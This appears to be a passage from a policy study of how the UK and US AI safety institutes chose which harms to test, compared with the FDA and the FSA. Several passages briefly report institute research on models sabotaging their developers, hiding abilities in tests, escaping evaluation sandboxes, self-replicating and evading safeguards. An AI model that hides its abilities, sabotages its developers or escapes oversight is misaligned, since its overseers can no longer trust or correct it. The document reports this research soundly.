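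The FDA owes much of its reputation to the thalidomide disaster, which mostly happened outside the United States. Doctors gave the sedative to pregnant women for nausea, and more than 10,000 children were born with malformations, often of the limbs. An American company applied to sell the drug in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a new medical reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, despite pressure from the company. The link to birth defects emerged in late 1961. When *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story the following summer, she became a national heroine, and President Kennedy gave her a medal.

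Senator Estes Kefauver, the kind of entrepreneur that Wilson's theory requires, had campaigned against the drug industry for years, but his bill was in trouble until the thalidomide story rescued it. The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it. Kefauver died the next year, but the FDA did not drift towards the companies, although a simple reading of Wilson might suggest that it would. Its reviewers had become known as the people who stopped thalidomide, and they would have been blamed for another such disaster.

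Wilson gave the FDA as an example of an agency afraid of scandal. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration*, a review of his book, mentions his passage on the agency's reluctance to approve drugs that might turn out to have dangerous side effects. That caution also has victims, but a patient who dies while a useful drug awaits approval rarely becomes a news story, because nobody can be sure the drug would have saved him. People with AIDS were an exception, because they knew who they were and what they were waiting for. In 1988 they protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency moved to give patients with life-threatening illnesses faster access to new drugs. Organised pressure could change the behaviour even of an agency with a strong reason to be careful.

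Carpenter's formal models treat drug approval as a decision about when to stop waiting for more evidence. A cruder inequality captures what matters for a choice between tasks. Suppose officials could move some staff from everyday work to preventing a disaster. Let Δp be the amount by which they think this would reduce the chance of the disaster, a the share of the blame they would expect to bear, B the damage that full blame would do to their agency, and c the credit they would lose by neglecting everyday work. They have a reason to move the staff if

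Δp × a × B > c.

If Δp is 0.001, B is 1,000 and c is 0.5, an agency that expects 90% of the blame compares 0.9 with 0.5 and moves the staff, while one that expects 20% compares 0.2 with 0.5 and leaves them where they are. The FDA's expected share of the blame, a, was high because a reviewer's name was on the file and the agency could have kept the drug off the market. The FSA could expect a smaller share because it shared responsibility with the Treasury and the Bank of England, and its own doctrine held a bank's directors primarily responsible for the bank's risks.

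An agency guards against a rare disaster when its officials expect the agency to be blamed for it, believe they could prevent it, and fear the blame more than they value the credit for everyday work. The blame affects their choices only if they expect it beforehand. MPs and newspapers blamed the FSA after Northern Rock, and its duties passed to two new regulators in 2013, but this came too late to influence its work in 2005. Expectations are hard to observe, so a scholar can too easily explain any neglected disaster by saying that officials had not expected blame. The theory is more convincing where scholars can predict the blame from an agency's legal powers or past scandals.

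### Accepted economics as a rival explanation

Perhaps the FSA neglected bank collapse because most economists and regulators thought it unlikely. In Turner's account, the FSA believed that markets generally correct themselves and discipline firms better than regulators can. The International Monetary Fund, whose job includes warning of financial danger, suggested in April 2006 that banks had become less vulnerable to shocks because they had passed their credit risks on to other investors. Regulators around the world concentrated on individual firms and paid too little attention to the whole system. American supervisors, who worked under different laws and faced different interest groups, also missed the danger. The FSA's board reaffirmed its approach in March 2008, six months after the run. According to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, it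 repeated that boards and managements carried the primary responsibility for their firms.

This objection is serious and probably explains much of what the FSA failed to see. Trust in markets to correct themselves lowers Δp in the inequality, because officials who hold it see little to gain from extra supervision. If Δp were 0.0001 in the example above, even an agency that expected to take all the blame would compare 0.1 with 0.5 and leave its staff on everyday work.

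The FSA's philosophy does not explain everything it did. It held the same philosophy in 2002–04, when it greatly strengthened its prudential supervision of insurers, which Turner thought helped them to withstand the crisis. Two insurers had recently embarrassed the FSA. Equitable Life closed to new customers in 2000 because it could not meet its pension guarantees, and Independent Insurance collapsed in 2001. Critics said the FSA had done too little about Independent, and in 2008 Moore still described Equitable Life as the benchmark for a public savaging of the authority. Concern for its reputation seems to have shaped priorities within the agency, with more effort going where it had last been blamed for a failure. But falling share prices had also weakened insurers by 2002, so the FSA may have been responding to a visible danger.

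Economic ideas also need to survive criticism. Turner records that the IMF warned several times about rapid credit growth, and that rich countries often ignored its warnings. Banks had reason to welcome the theory that they could manage their own risks, and no organised group had an equal interest in attacking it. On this view, the accepted economics and the lack of organised opposition reinforced each other. James (2022), in *Ideas Learning and Reputation*, reaches a similar conclusion about the United States. He compares the rules for banks and for asset managers between 2008 and 2018, and argues that their strictness depended on how regulators' ideas interacted with the reputational pressures they felt. His evidence comes from after the crisis, when regulators knew how a failure would hurt them, so it applies less to officials who have never seen one.

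### Blame for a danger that an AI institute missed

An AI institute that cannot block a model has less reason to fear blame than the FDA. If someone used a model it had tested to make a weapon, the public would probably blame the developer first and ministers second. The institute can increase its own share of the blame by publishing a test result before a model's release, which links it to the model, and reduce that share by stating that its tests are not safety certificates. Its title also matters, because a body with "security" in its name could hardly deny responsibility for a terrorist attack but could say that a biased hiring tool was another regulator's job.

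The reputation theory therefore predicts that an institute will favour the dangers in its title and those on which it has already published results, because it expects to be blamed for them, even when nobody lobbies for that work. The constituency force instead favours work that has organised supporters. Heavy, lasting work on a danger for which no one would hold the institute responsible would count against both explanations. It would suggest that the work came from the convictions of the institute's staff, or of outside safety researchers who act as Kefauver did for patients.

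## The UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to June 2026

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would study crimes such as the making of child sexual abuse images. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". These statements are hard to reconcile, but readers can check which proved true against the plans, test results and research that the institute published before and after the announcement.

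### The founders

The institute began as a taskforce with a broader job. The government announced £100 million for it in April 2023, and in September ministers told Parliament its purpose was to help the country adopt "the next generation of safe AI". When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced models, who had paused his doctorate to join. Within 11 weeks, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team included researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations.

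Three of the advisory board's first seven members were senior national security officials: the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; the deputy national security adviser; and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The others were an investor who was helping to organise the AI safety summit and a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. None of the seven came from an equality or consumer organisation.

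Hogarth's first partners had a similar slant. ARC Evals assessed catastrophic risks, such as models that can copy themselves, Trail of Bits specialised in cybersecurity, and the Center for AI Safety worked on dangers to society as a whole. Only the Collective Intelligence Project, whose two founders came on secondment, was there to develop "social evaluations". By the end of October 2023 Hogarth had 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems (Hogarth 2023).

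Hogarth said in the February 2025 press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The board and the partners support this claim, and his first progress report gave cyber attacks and biology as its two examples of growing danger. But he was speaking alongside the minister who had just changed the remit, so he had reason to stress continuity. The plan that ministers published when the taskforce became an institute in November 2023 fits his claim less well.

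According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the new institute kept the taskforce's chair and advisory board. But Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the department took over finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. The institute's testers therefore did not have to compete for staff with colleagues promoting AI, unlike bank supervisors at the FSA, who had competed with colleagues dealing with customers.

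### Bias in the launch plan

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, as quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that could help attackers, for example in cyber crime or biology; societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination; how well safeguards worked; and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators. It stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

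Two other parts of the plan favoured the rarer dangers. Ministers defined the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Researchers had documented biased software for years, whereas a model that suddenly became good at designing pathogens would surprise almost everyone. Ministers also argued that only governments could run national security tests, because these need very sensitive knowledge, and that the institute should do research that others could not or would not do. A university can test a chatbot for sexism without such knowledge, so a small government body has a good reason to put weapons first, and that reason does not depend on any of Wilson's four forces.

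Staff still tested for bias. The institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes two experiments that staff presented at the summit. In one, they repeated earlier academic work on image generators and found that newer models drew better pictures but kept the stereotypes. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still drew mostly people who were not white.

In the other experiment, they invented profiles of teenagers with different hobbies and school subjects, and had a language model act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. They then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian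 74%. The researchers chose careers because biased advice could cost the user earnings.

This result was striking and as easy to count as any cyber score. Yet the same staff wrote that their next studies of societal impact would pay particular attention to "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning AI's effects on people's minds and beliefs. The institute's first technical results on leading models, published in May 2024, included nothing on societal impacts. The institute had dropped bias from its work about a year before Kyle took it out of the remit.

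One likely reason is the background of Chris Summerfield, the Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience whom the UK AI Safety Institute appointed in February 2024 to lead its work on societal impacts. A scientist who has spent his career studying how people think and decide would probably study persuasion before discrimination law. Wilson would have classed this as the influence of prior training, and no one had to instruct Summerfield to do it.

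### The minister's explanations

Kyle belonged to the Labour government that had taken office in July 2024, seven months before the renaming. He gave his fullest account of the change ten days after the announcement, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not "centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". A spokesperson for his department went further, telling UKTN, a technology news site, that these two subjects had "never been priorities".

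The claim that bias was not a priority is defensible, since staff had given it much less attention than weapons or cyber attacks. It is wrong if it means that bias was outside the remit, because the previous government had put biased outputs and systemic discrimination into the launch plan, and the institute had run and published tests for both sexism and class bias. Kyle also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which the institute was not doing. None of the four areas in the launch plan was about freedom of speech, though staff had planned to test whether models could help with disinformation.

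On the same day Kyle (2025) gave other reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He appealed to evidence of danger, writing that AI capabilities relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the past 18 months. He also said the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation. He had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly. That instruction weakens the claim that nothing would change, because a minister does not need to instruct staff to do what they have always done.

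Foreign policy may also have played a part. The Independent noted that Britain had joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign an international agreement at an AI summit in Paris. In his published statements, Kyle does not mention American views as a reason for the new name.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" and feared the government would leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He warned that scandals over biased systems, such as those in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, could turn the public against AI. When the institute was launched in 2023, ministers had said it would build on the work of his organisation, among others. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade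 of ethical considerations in AI development".

Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop technical and social solutions to discrimination, and to work on AI assurance (ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely). Araujo and colleagues had defended narrow institutes on similar grounds. But Kyle named no body that would repeat the career advice test on new models, so the critics were right that no one was responsible for this kind of testing any longer.

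### Counting the publications

The UK AI Security Institute's publications are a better guide to what its staff did than the argument between critics and ministers, which was about words. The institute announces most of its research on its blog, which contains 25 posts from before the renaming and 56 from then until the end of June 2026. The table sorts them by title and one-line summary and counts each post once, under the harm it mainly concerns. Posts about partnerships, statistical methods, software tools or several harms at once go in the last row. Some posts have no date in the list, but their position shows which period they belong to.

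| Subject of post | Place on the grid | February 2024 to renaming | Renaming to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Social, frequent | 0 | 0 |
| Influence on users; work; AI in wider society | Social, mostly frequent | 2 | 8 |
| Fraud, child abuse imagery, other crime | Security, frequent | 0 | 3 |
| Cyber attack and defence | Security, frequent and rare | 1 | 6 |
| Chemistry and biology | Security, rare | 1 | 0 |
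| Loss of control, including alignment | Rare; social or security | 2 | 13 |
| Safeguards against misuse and tampering | Security, frequent and rare | 1 | 6 |
| No single harm | None | 18 | 20 |
| Total | | 25 | 56 |

Another reader might classify a few posts differently. A partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs could count as work on fraud, for example, and the bias experiments of 2024 are in the last row because they were part of a general post on evaluations. Only seven posts before the renaming concern a single harm, so percentages for that period mean little. The later column is more reliable because it has 36 such posts. Thirteen of them are about loss of control, including research on whether models would sabotage their developers' work, whether they hide their abilities in tests, and how to keep an agent from escaping the closed computer system in which evaluators run it.

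The blog understates the institute's work on weapons. In *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), staff listed "dual-use science", which covers chemistry and biology, as one of six kinds of risk but declined to describe it. The institute instead summarised the results of this work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Staff had written more than 280 open questions in each subject and set them for people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best were up to 60% ahead of them. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

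The length of the chapters in the Trends Report is a second measure of the institute's priorities. The chapter on chemistry, biology and cyber attacks takes 11 pages, societal impacts 8, safeguards 6, loss of control 5, AI agents 4 and openly released models 3. Frequent social harms therefore had more space than loss of control ten months after a minister had supposedly turned the institute towards security. The societal impacts chapter covers persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of AI in finance, but not bias. The report says it covers effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves out more diffuse economic and environmental ones.

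The same six-part agenda shows where the institute's staff placed these subjects after the renaming. Criminal misuse belongs with the frequent security harms, dual-use science belongs with the rare ones, and cyber misuse covers both. "Autonomous systems" is the institute's name for loss of control. The other two parts, "human influence" and "societal resilience", mostly concern ordinary use with no attacker, such as people relying too much on AI or getting wrong answers about their health. Staff described societal resilience as new in 2025. The renaming had removed bias from the frequent social harms the institute covered, and within three months the institute was adding others.

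The institute's grants suggest a stronger emphasis on rare dangers. In October 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 each for research on the safety of AI in society. It announced 20 awards in April 2025, worth at most £4 million in total under that limit. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. New partners had brought that fund to £27 million. Some of that money came from outside the institute, so the two totals are not fully comparable.

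### Persuasion and emotional reliance

The institute continued its research on human influence through its change of name. In one set of experiments, staff measured people's views on political issues before and after conversations with chatbots. Larger models changed people's minds more, but extra training designed to make models persuasive mattered more than size, and let small models that anybody can download rival the largest commercial ones. The same factors also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

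A separate study found less reason to worry. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to look up election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. But in randomised trials, people who used a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and both groups' belief in misinformation fell by about the same amount. An institute that only wanted to justify studying this subject would have had little reason to publicise the result.

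Staff also surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Staff then studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, which offers AI companions. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual number, and many people described symptoms of withdrawal such as anxiety and lost sleep. People who post about an outage are not typical users, so this shows only that some users depend heavily on the service.

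Most of these harms are frequent and involve no attacker, but the research survived partly because staff connected it to security. They wrote in the agenda that a chatbot's skill at reading and deceiving people was "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control", and that studies of influence could help colleagues who worked on cyber attacks, since attackers often trick employees into giving them access. These connections are real, but they would be harder to make for a lender's biased credit model, which may be another reason why the institute kept its research on persuasion but not on bias.

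### Fraud and child abuse imagery

The clearest change of 2025 was the criminal misuse team, which worked with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle used it to replace one set of everyday harms with another that can be blamed on criminals. The institute had already given crime some attention. Its launch plan mentioned cyber crime, and at the 2023 summit it worked with ARC Evals to show an AI agent attempting a phishing attack.

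The criminal misuse team grew slowly. Five months after Kyle launched it, the institute was still advertising for someone to lead its work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* described how criminals already used AI to impersonate people in scams and to trick people into giving up information. The institute filed this post under societal resilience, so its staff drew the line between security and social harm in a different place from Kyle. Staff called child abuse imagery an "emerging area" in May 2025 and published their approach to it that December.

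Its first tests looked much like the institute's other work. Staff and government partners wrote a set of requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from an employer without being caught. They reworded each request many times, gave every version to a range of models, and had another model mark each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. This method produces a score quickly, but staff acknowledged that it covers only text, only single questions and only willingness to help. It doesn't measure whether the advice would work or whether a fraudster needs it. By early 2026 they had a framework for measuring how much models could help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

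The FBI's history suggested that staff given a new subject would keep their old methods, and these tests fit that prediction. The institute also planned to work with developers and the police to analyse what criminals actually ask chatbots, which would be a new method for it. Even so, three blog posts in 16 months and no chapter in the Trends Report are little output for one of the minister's main announcements.

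### Scores, convictions, ministers and allies

If staff drift towards work they can count, the institute's work on cyber attack should have grown most. By May 2025 the institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests. The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and soon after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step simulations. Few other subjects produce results that a minister can understand so easily. After the renaming, only cyber attack, loss of control, influence and safeguards had more than three posts each.

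But loss of control had twice as many posts as cyber attack. Staff built scored tests for part of the subject, such as a benchmark of 50 tasks that an AI system might need to complete to copy itself across the internet. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other parts have no agreed score. Staff wanted to know how often a model would try to cause serious harm on its own initiative, but wrote that measuring such rare behaviour would require new techniques. The Alignment Project put millions of pounds into similarly open questions. Measurable outputs therefore help explain which tests staff built, but not why they spent so much effort on loss of control.

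The staff's convictions explain that better. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher hired early on, became the institute's chief scientist. Jade Leung, chief technology officer from 2024 and later vice-chair, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and Pawan Mudigonda, a research director, came from Google DeepMind. The institute's website also describes policy and strategy staff from the prime minister's office and the national security community. Technical staff grew from 23 in February 2024 to more than 30 that May, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and later to over 100. They presented ten papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, on subjects from misuse to loss of control, according to the institute's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025). Researchers who want the respect of their old colleagues in the laboratories have good reason to work on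 problems those colleagues consider important.

The press release about the renaming did not mention loss of control, yet it became the largest subject on the blog. This is the strongest evidence that culture mattered, but it does not show that staff resisted their minister. In both his statement and his letter, Kyle warned that dangers might come "from the models themselves", and he cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The institute housed that report's secretariat, so its staff had helped to produce the evidence on which Kyle based his view. It is therefore hard to say whether the minister or the staff set the direction.

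Kyle's influence was more obvious in the institute's peripheral work. He removed bias from the remit, ordered tests of foreign and open models, and created a team for crime. Other parts of government also made requests. In February 2026 staff published a pilot study with the new Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises productivity at common tasks, which has little to do with security. None of this displaced the institute's existing research. Kyle kept Hogarth as chair, and he did not make the institute fund its new duties from its old budget, as Bush had done with the agencies he merged in 2003.

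According to Mint, the institute received £240 million in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million presumably covers several years, since it would last less than four at that rate. The original £100 million was also meant to last several years, so the annual budget had risen considerably. FEMA's history suggested that social research would survive a change of title if an agency's funding grew with its duties. At UK AISI, social research did survive, except for work on bias. The word "security" may have helped the institute win the money in a year when the government was promoting both defence and growth, but no published document shows that it did.

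The evidence of danger explains some of this record, since models improved quickly at biology and hacking, but it does not explain why crime replaced bias as a subject. The institute's own test had found large class differences in career advice, and no later result suggested that the problem had gone away. Kyle added crime before staff looked for the evidence, and after the team had started, staff wrote that it was "uncertain which areas of criminality are most likely to be scaled through AI".

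Outside support was also unequal. When Kyle announced the new name, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyber defence, were partners in the new remit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the press release that his company would go on working closely with the institute, and the release also included an agreement between the government and Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. The critics could give interviews, but the institute did not depend on them for secret knowledge, models or money. Wilson's theory of organised interests would predict this contrast, although child protection charities, which might have been expected to support the new work, hardly appear in the record.

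Companies mattered most, because they chose whether to give the institute early access to their models. In return, they received expert testing that they could use to improve their products. Staff found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined and reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. A regulator might have published the names, but the Trends Report left them out, stating that it was not intended to compare particular models or developers.

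The institute did name models in its cyber evaluations, where the main finding was usually that a new product was more capable than the last. Such a result worries governments, but a company can also use it as an advertisement. Findings about bias would have embarrassed the same companies and given them nothing to advertise. There is no sign that any company asked the institute to drop the subject, and staff had largely stopped working on it before Kyle announced the change. But after the announcement, no organisation on which the institute relied had a reason to ask it to resume the work.

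## The US AI institute inside a standards agency, 2023 to June 2026

The American government announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the same week Britain launched its own. The British institute answered to one technology secretary. The American one was a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, so its director had superiors at NIST, at the department and in the White House. In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to office after promising to repeal his predecessor's order on AI. The American institute's work should have changed soon afterwards if political principals decide what an institute works on, but stayed mostly the same if culture does.

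### Why the institute went to NIST

President Biden directed NIST to set up the institute, according to a May 2024 NIST statement. No law created it. NIST develops measurement methods and helps write technical standards, which companies generally adopt by choice. It does not inspect or fine companies.

In 2023 Biden's advisers negotiated a voluntary arrangement under which AI companies would let the government test their newest models before release. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, recalled that the government created the institute chiefly to design and run those tests. Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, did not take part in the negotiations. He thinks they were easy because the companies could then say that an outside body had tested their models, and might be better protected if they were sued after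 a disaster. Creating a regulator with the power to demand models would have required a law, but the Commerce Department could add a unit to NIST without a vote in Congress. NIST was also used to working with companies that took part voluntarily.

This made the institute quick to set up but easy to change. Reich said the department paid for it with "couch change" from its own budget. Stanford paid for Reich, under an American law that lets universities and foundations lend people to the government. When the team held a retreat in the summer of 2024, 20 or 25 people came.

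NIST already ran a similar scheme for facial recognition software. Since 2017 it has tested products that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Buyers can use the rankings to choose between products. The tests reveal when a system works worse for some groups than for others, which is a frequent, social harm. NIST's guidance on managing AI risks also treats safety as just one of several qualities of trustworthy AI, including privacy and fairness "with harmful bias managed". An institute that took its subjects from its parent agency would therefore have tested chatbots for discrimination, and NIST had already shown how to score such a test.

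The institute adopted NIST's habit of consulting widely. In February 2024 the Commerce Department formed a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups to help develop guidelines. A group this large and varied can probably agree more easily on how to run a test than on which harms matter most.

### What the staff tested in 2024

The department's founding announcement gave the institute three jobs. Staff would support standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content so that people could tell a faked picture or recording from a real one, and provide places where researchers could test for new risks and deal with known ones. Only the second job concerned a particular harm, which was an everyday one.

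In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It published two evaluations before the end of the year. The November report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Staff found that the model was more capable than its predecessor and that publicly known methods could bypass its safeguards. The December report on OpenAI's o1 covered the same subjects except safeguards, and o1 performed better than the comparison models in some areas and worse in others.

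The two reports contain seven tests: two on biology, two on cyber attack, two on software and AI development, and one on safeguards. None of these published tests concerned discrimination, fraud or faked content, though the institute's standards work did cover synthetic content. Only the software tests were not mainly about attackers. They bear on loss of control, since a model that is good at AI research could help to build its own successors. In January 2025 NIST also published a second draft of guidelines for developers on the misuse of powerful models.

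The staff's background and earlier White House decisions are better explanations for this choice than the ease of measuring bias or NIST's own experience, both of which favored the opposite choice. Paul Christiano, who led the testing, had spent his career on the safety of advanced AI. He could choose how to test, but the White House had largely chosen the subjects before he arrived. Reich listed the subjects of the 2023 commitments as biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, cyber attacks and "autonomous replication", which means a model copying itself without human help.

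Reich also has a theory about how weapons came to dominate. In the mid-2010s, people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, worried that AI might one day wipe out humanity. National security officials found this hard to take seriously. Researchers began to speak of catastrophic risk instead of extinction, and showed officials how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The demonstrations got attention, and Washington stayed focused on weapons. Reich could not name anyone who had planned this, but he knows the movement well. He sat on the board of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, when it gave rise to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. If he is right, these researchers did for AI what Senator Kefauver did for drug safety, taking up the cause of people who did not yet know they were at risk.

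The staff meanwhile limited the blame they could expect. Reich worried that the public would think the institute certified models as safe. He and his colleagues were "always at pains" to deny this, and to explain that they tested for a narrow set of dangers and made no judgment about ordinary uses. The reputation theory would predict this of a body that cannot stop a model's release. The disclaimer also meant that nobody could blame the institute for missing a biased hiring tool.

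### Spring 2025: the staff survive

On his third day back in office, Trump signed an order that revoked Biden's AI policy and gave officials 180 days to review everything that followed from it. The institute faced a more immediate danger from a memo unrelated to AI. On Trump's first day, the government's personnel office had suggested that agencies consider dismissing "probationary" employees, mostly people hired or promoted recently. The institute was about a year old, so virtually all of its staff were probationary, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Dismissing them would have threatened the institute's existence, but the dismissals did not happen, and the administration later clarified that the memo was not an order to fire anyone.

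The director, Elizabeth Kelly, and a few others left. In March 2025 Reich said the vast majority of people hired under Biden were still there and no company had withdrawn from the voluntary arrangement. He thought the institute's narrow focus had helped, because the new administration had as much reason as the old one to worry about biological weapons and automated cyber attacks. On this view, the founders had chosen subjects that either party could support. Bias would not have been one of them, since many Republicans see official tests for it as a way of policing opinion, while many Democrats see them as protection for civil rights.

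### "Demonstrable risks"

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, because its agreements and guidelines were voluntary. He also promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

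Lutnick gave the centre six duties. It would:

- help to write guidelines and voluntary standards on the security of AI systems;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security;
- assess American and rival AI systems, the use of foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition";
- look for security weaknesses, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems;
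- coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

The authentication of AI-generated content, one of the three original jobs, was no longer on the list.

In its tests the centre would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In practice, the word "demonstrable" probably served to exclude the more speculative fears about AI. Lutnick's examples did not include loss of control, although "such as" left staff some room to study it. The word does not explain the examples he did choose. Biological weapons would be a strange choice if it meant harms that had already happened, and Brookings cited a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND with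 some evidence that chatbots of the time helped unskilled attackers no more than the internet did. If it meant anything a test could reveal, the list should have included bias, which NIST had been measuring in facial recognition for eight years.

Brookings, which wanted to preserve the institute, had made the same distinction three months before Lutnick. It described the danger of runaway AI as "speculative and distracting" and contrasted it with the real risks of weapons, disinformation and cyber attack. The preference among Washington policymakers for focusing on attackers rather than accidents therefore extended beyond one party.

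NIST told its advisory committee that month that the centre would stay inside the agency and work with its laboratories (NIST (2025)). Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, wrote that the institute "was dismantled and repurposed in less than 2 years". MacKenzie's group wanted the testing to continue with bipartisan support, while Wallsten was arguing for a research body outside government. "Repurposed" is a fair description of the new duties, but "dismantled" is inaccurate because the body kept its staff and its place in NIST.

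### DeepSeek and the race with China

Competition with China is the one new subject that does not fit the grid of harms. A Chinese company outselling an American one in software neither injures identifiable people nor causes a sudden disaster. Part of Lutnick's request concerns an ordinary security risk, since a hidden backdoor in a foreign model could let a hostile state into an American network. But the state of the competition and the spread of foreign systems are questions about markets and national power.

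The subject became urgent in the weeks around Trump's inauguration. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4o according to DeepSeek's published results. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run, which is only part of the cost of developing a model. Training the earlier GPT-4 cost about $100 million. In January DeepSeek released R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, and on 27 January the American chip company NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The security firm Enkrypt AI then tested R1 and found it more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and material related to chemical and biological weapons.

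This gives some support to the rival explanation, in which an institute follows the evidence of danger. But Enkrypt AI also found that R1 was more likely to produce biased content, and Lutnick took up the other dangers but not bias. The same news reached London, where Peter Kyle told the UK AI Security Institute to test models from any country but did not ask it to report on who was winning. The two governments had much the same evidence, so the difference must come from the governments themselves.

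Political principals are the best explanation, particularly the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, so its secretary would naturally ask how American products compare with foreign ones. American AI companies also stood to gain, since a government report that a cheap Chinese rival is weaker or less secure could help them sell their own models, but there is no evidence that they asked for the work.

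The staff had little reason to resist. NIST had already ranked rival facial recognition products, and an evaluator can run the same tests on a Chinese model as on an American one. FBI agents similarly accepted drug cases that their predecessors had avoided, once they could investigate them in the usual way. The centre has since published technical assessments of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, though it has revealed little about how it evaluates models.

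### Four days in April

By early 2026 the centre was doing both kinds of work it had inherited. On the standards side, it had started an initiative on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and had partnered with the nonprofit OpenMined to develop ways of testing AI systems without exposing confidential data, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). It had also tested dozens of models.

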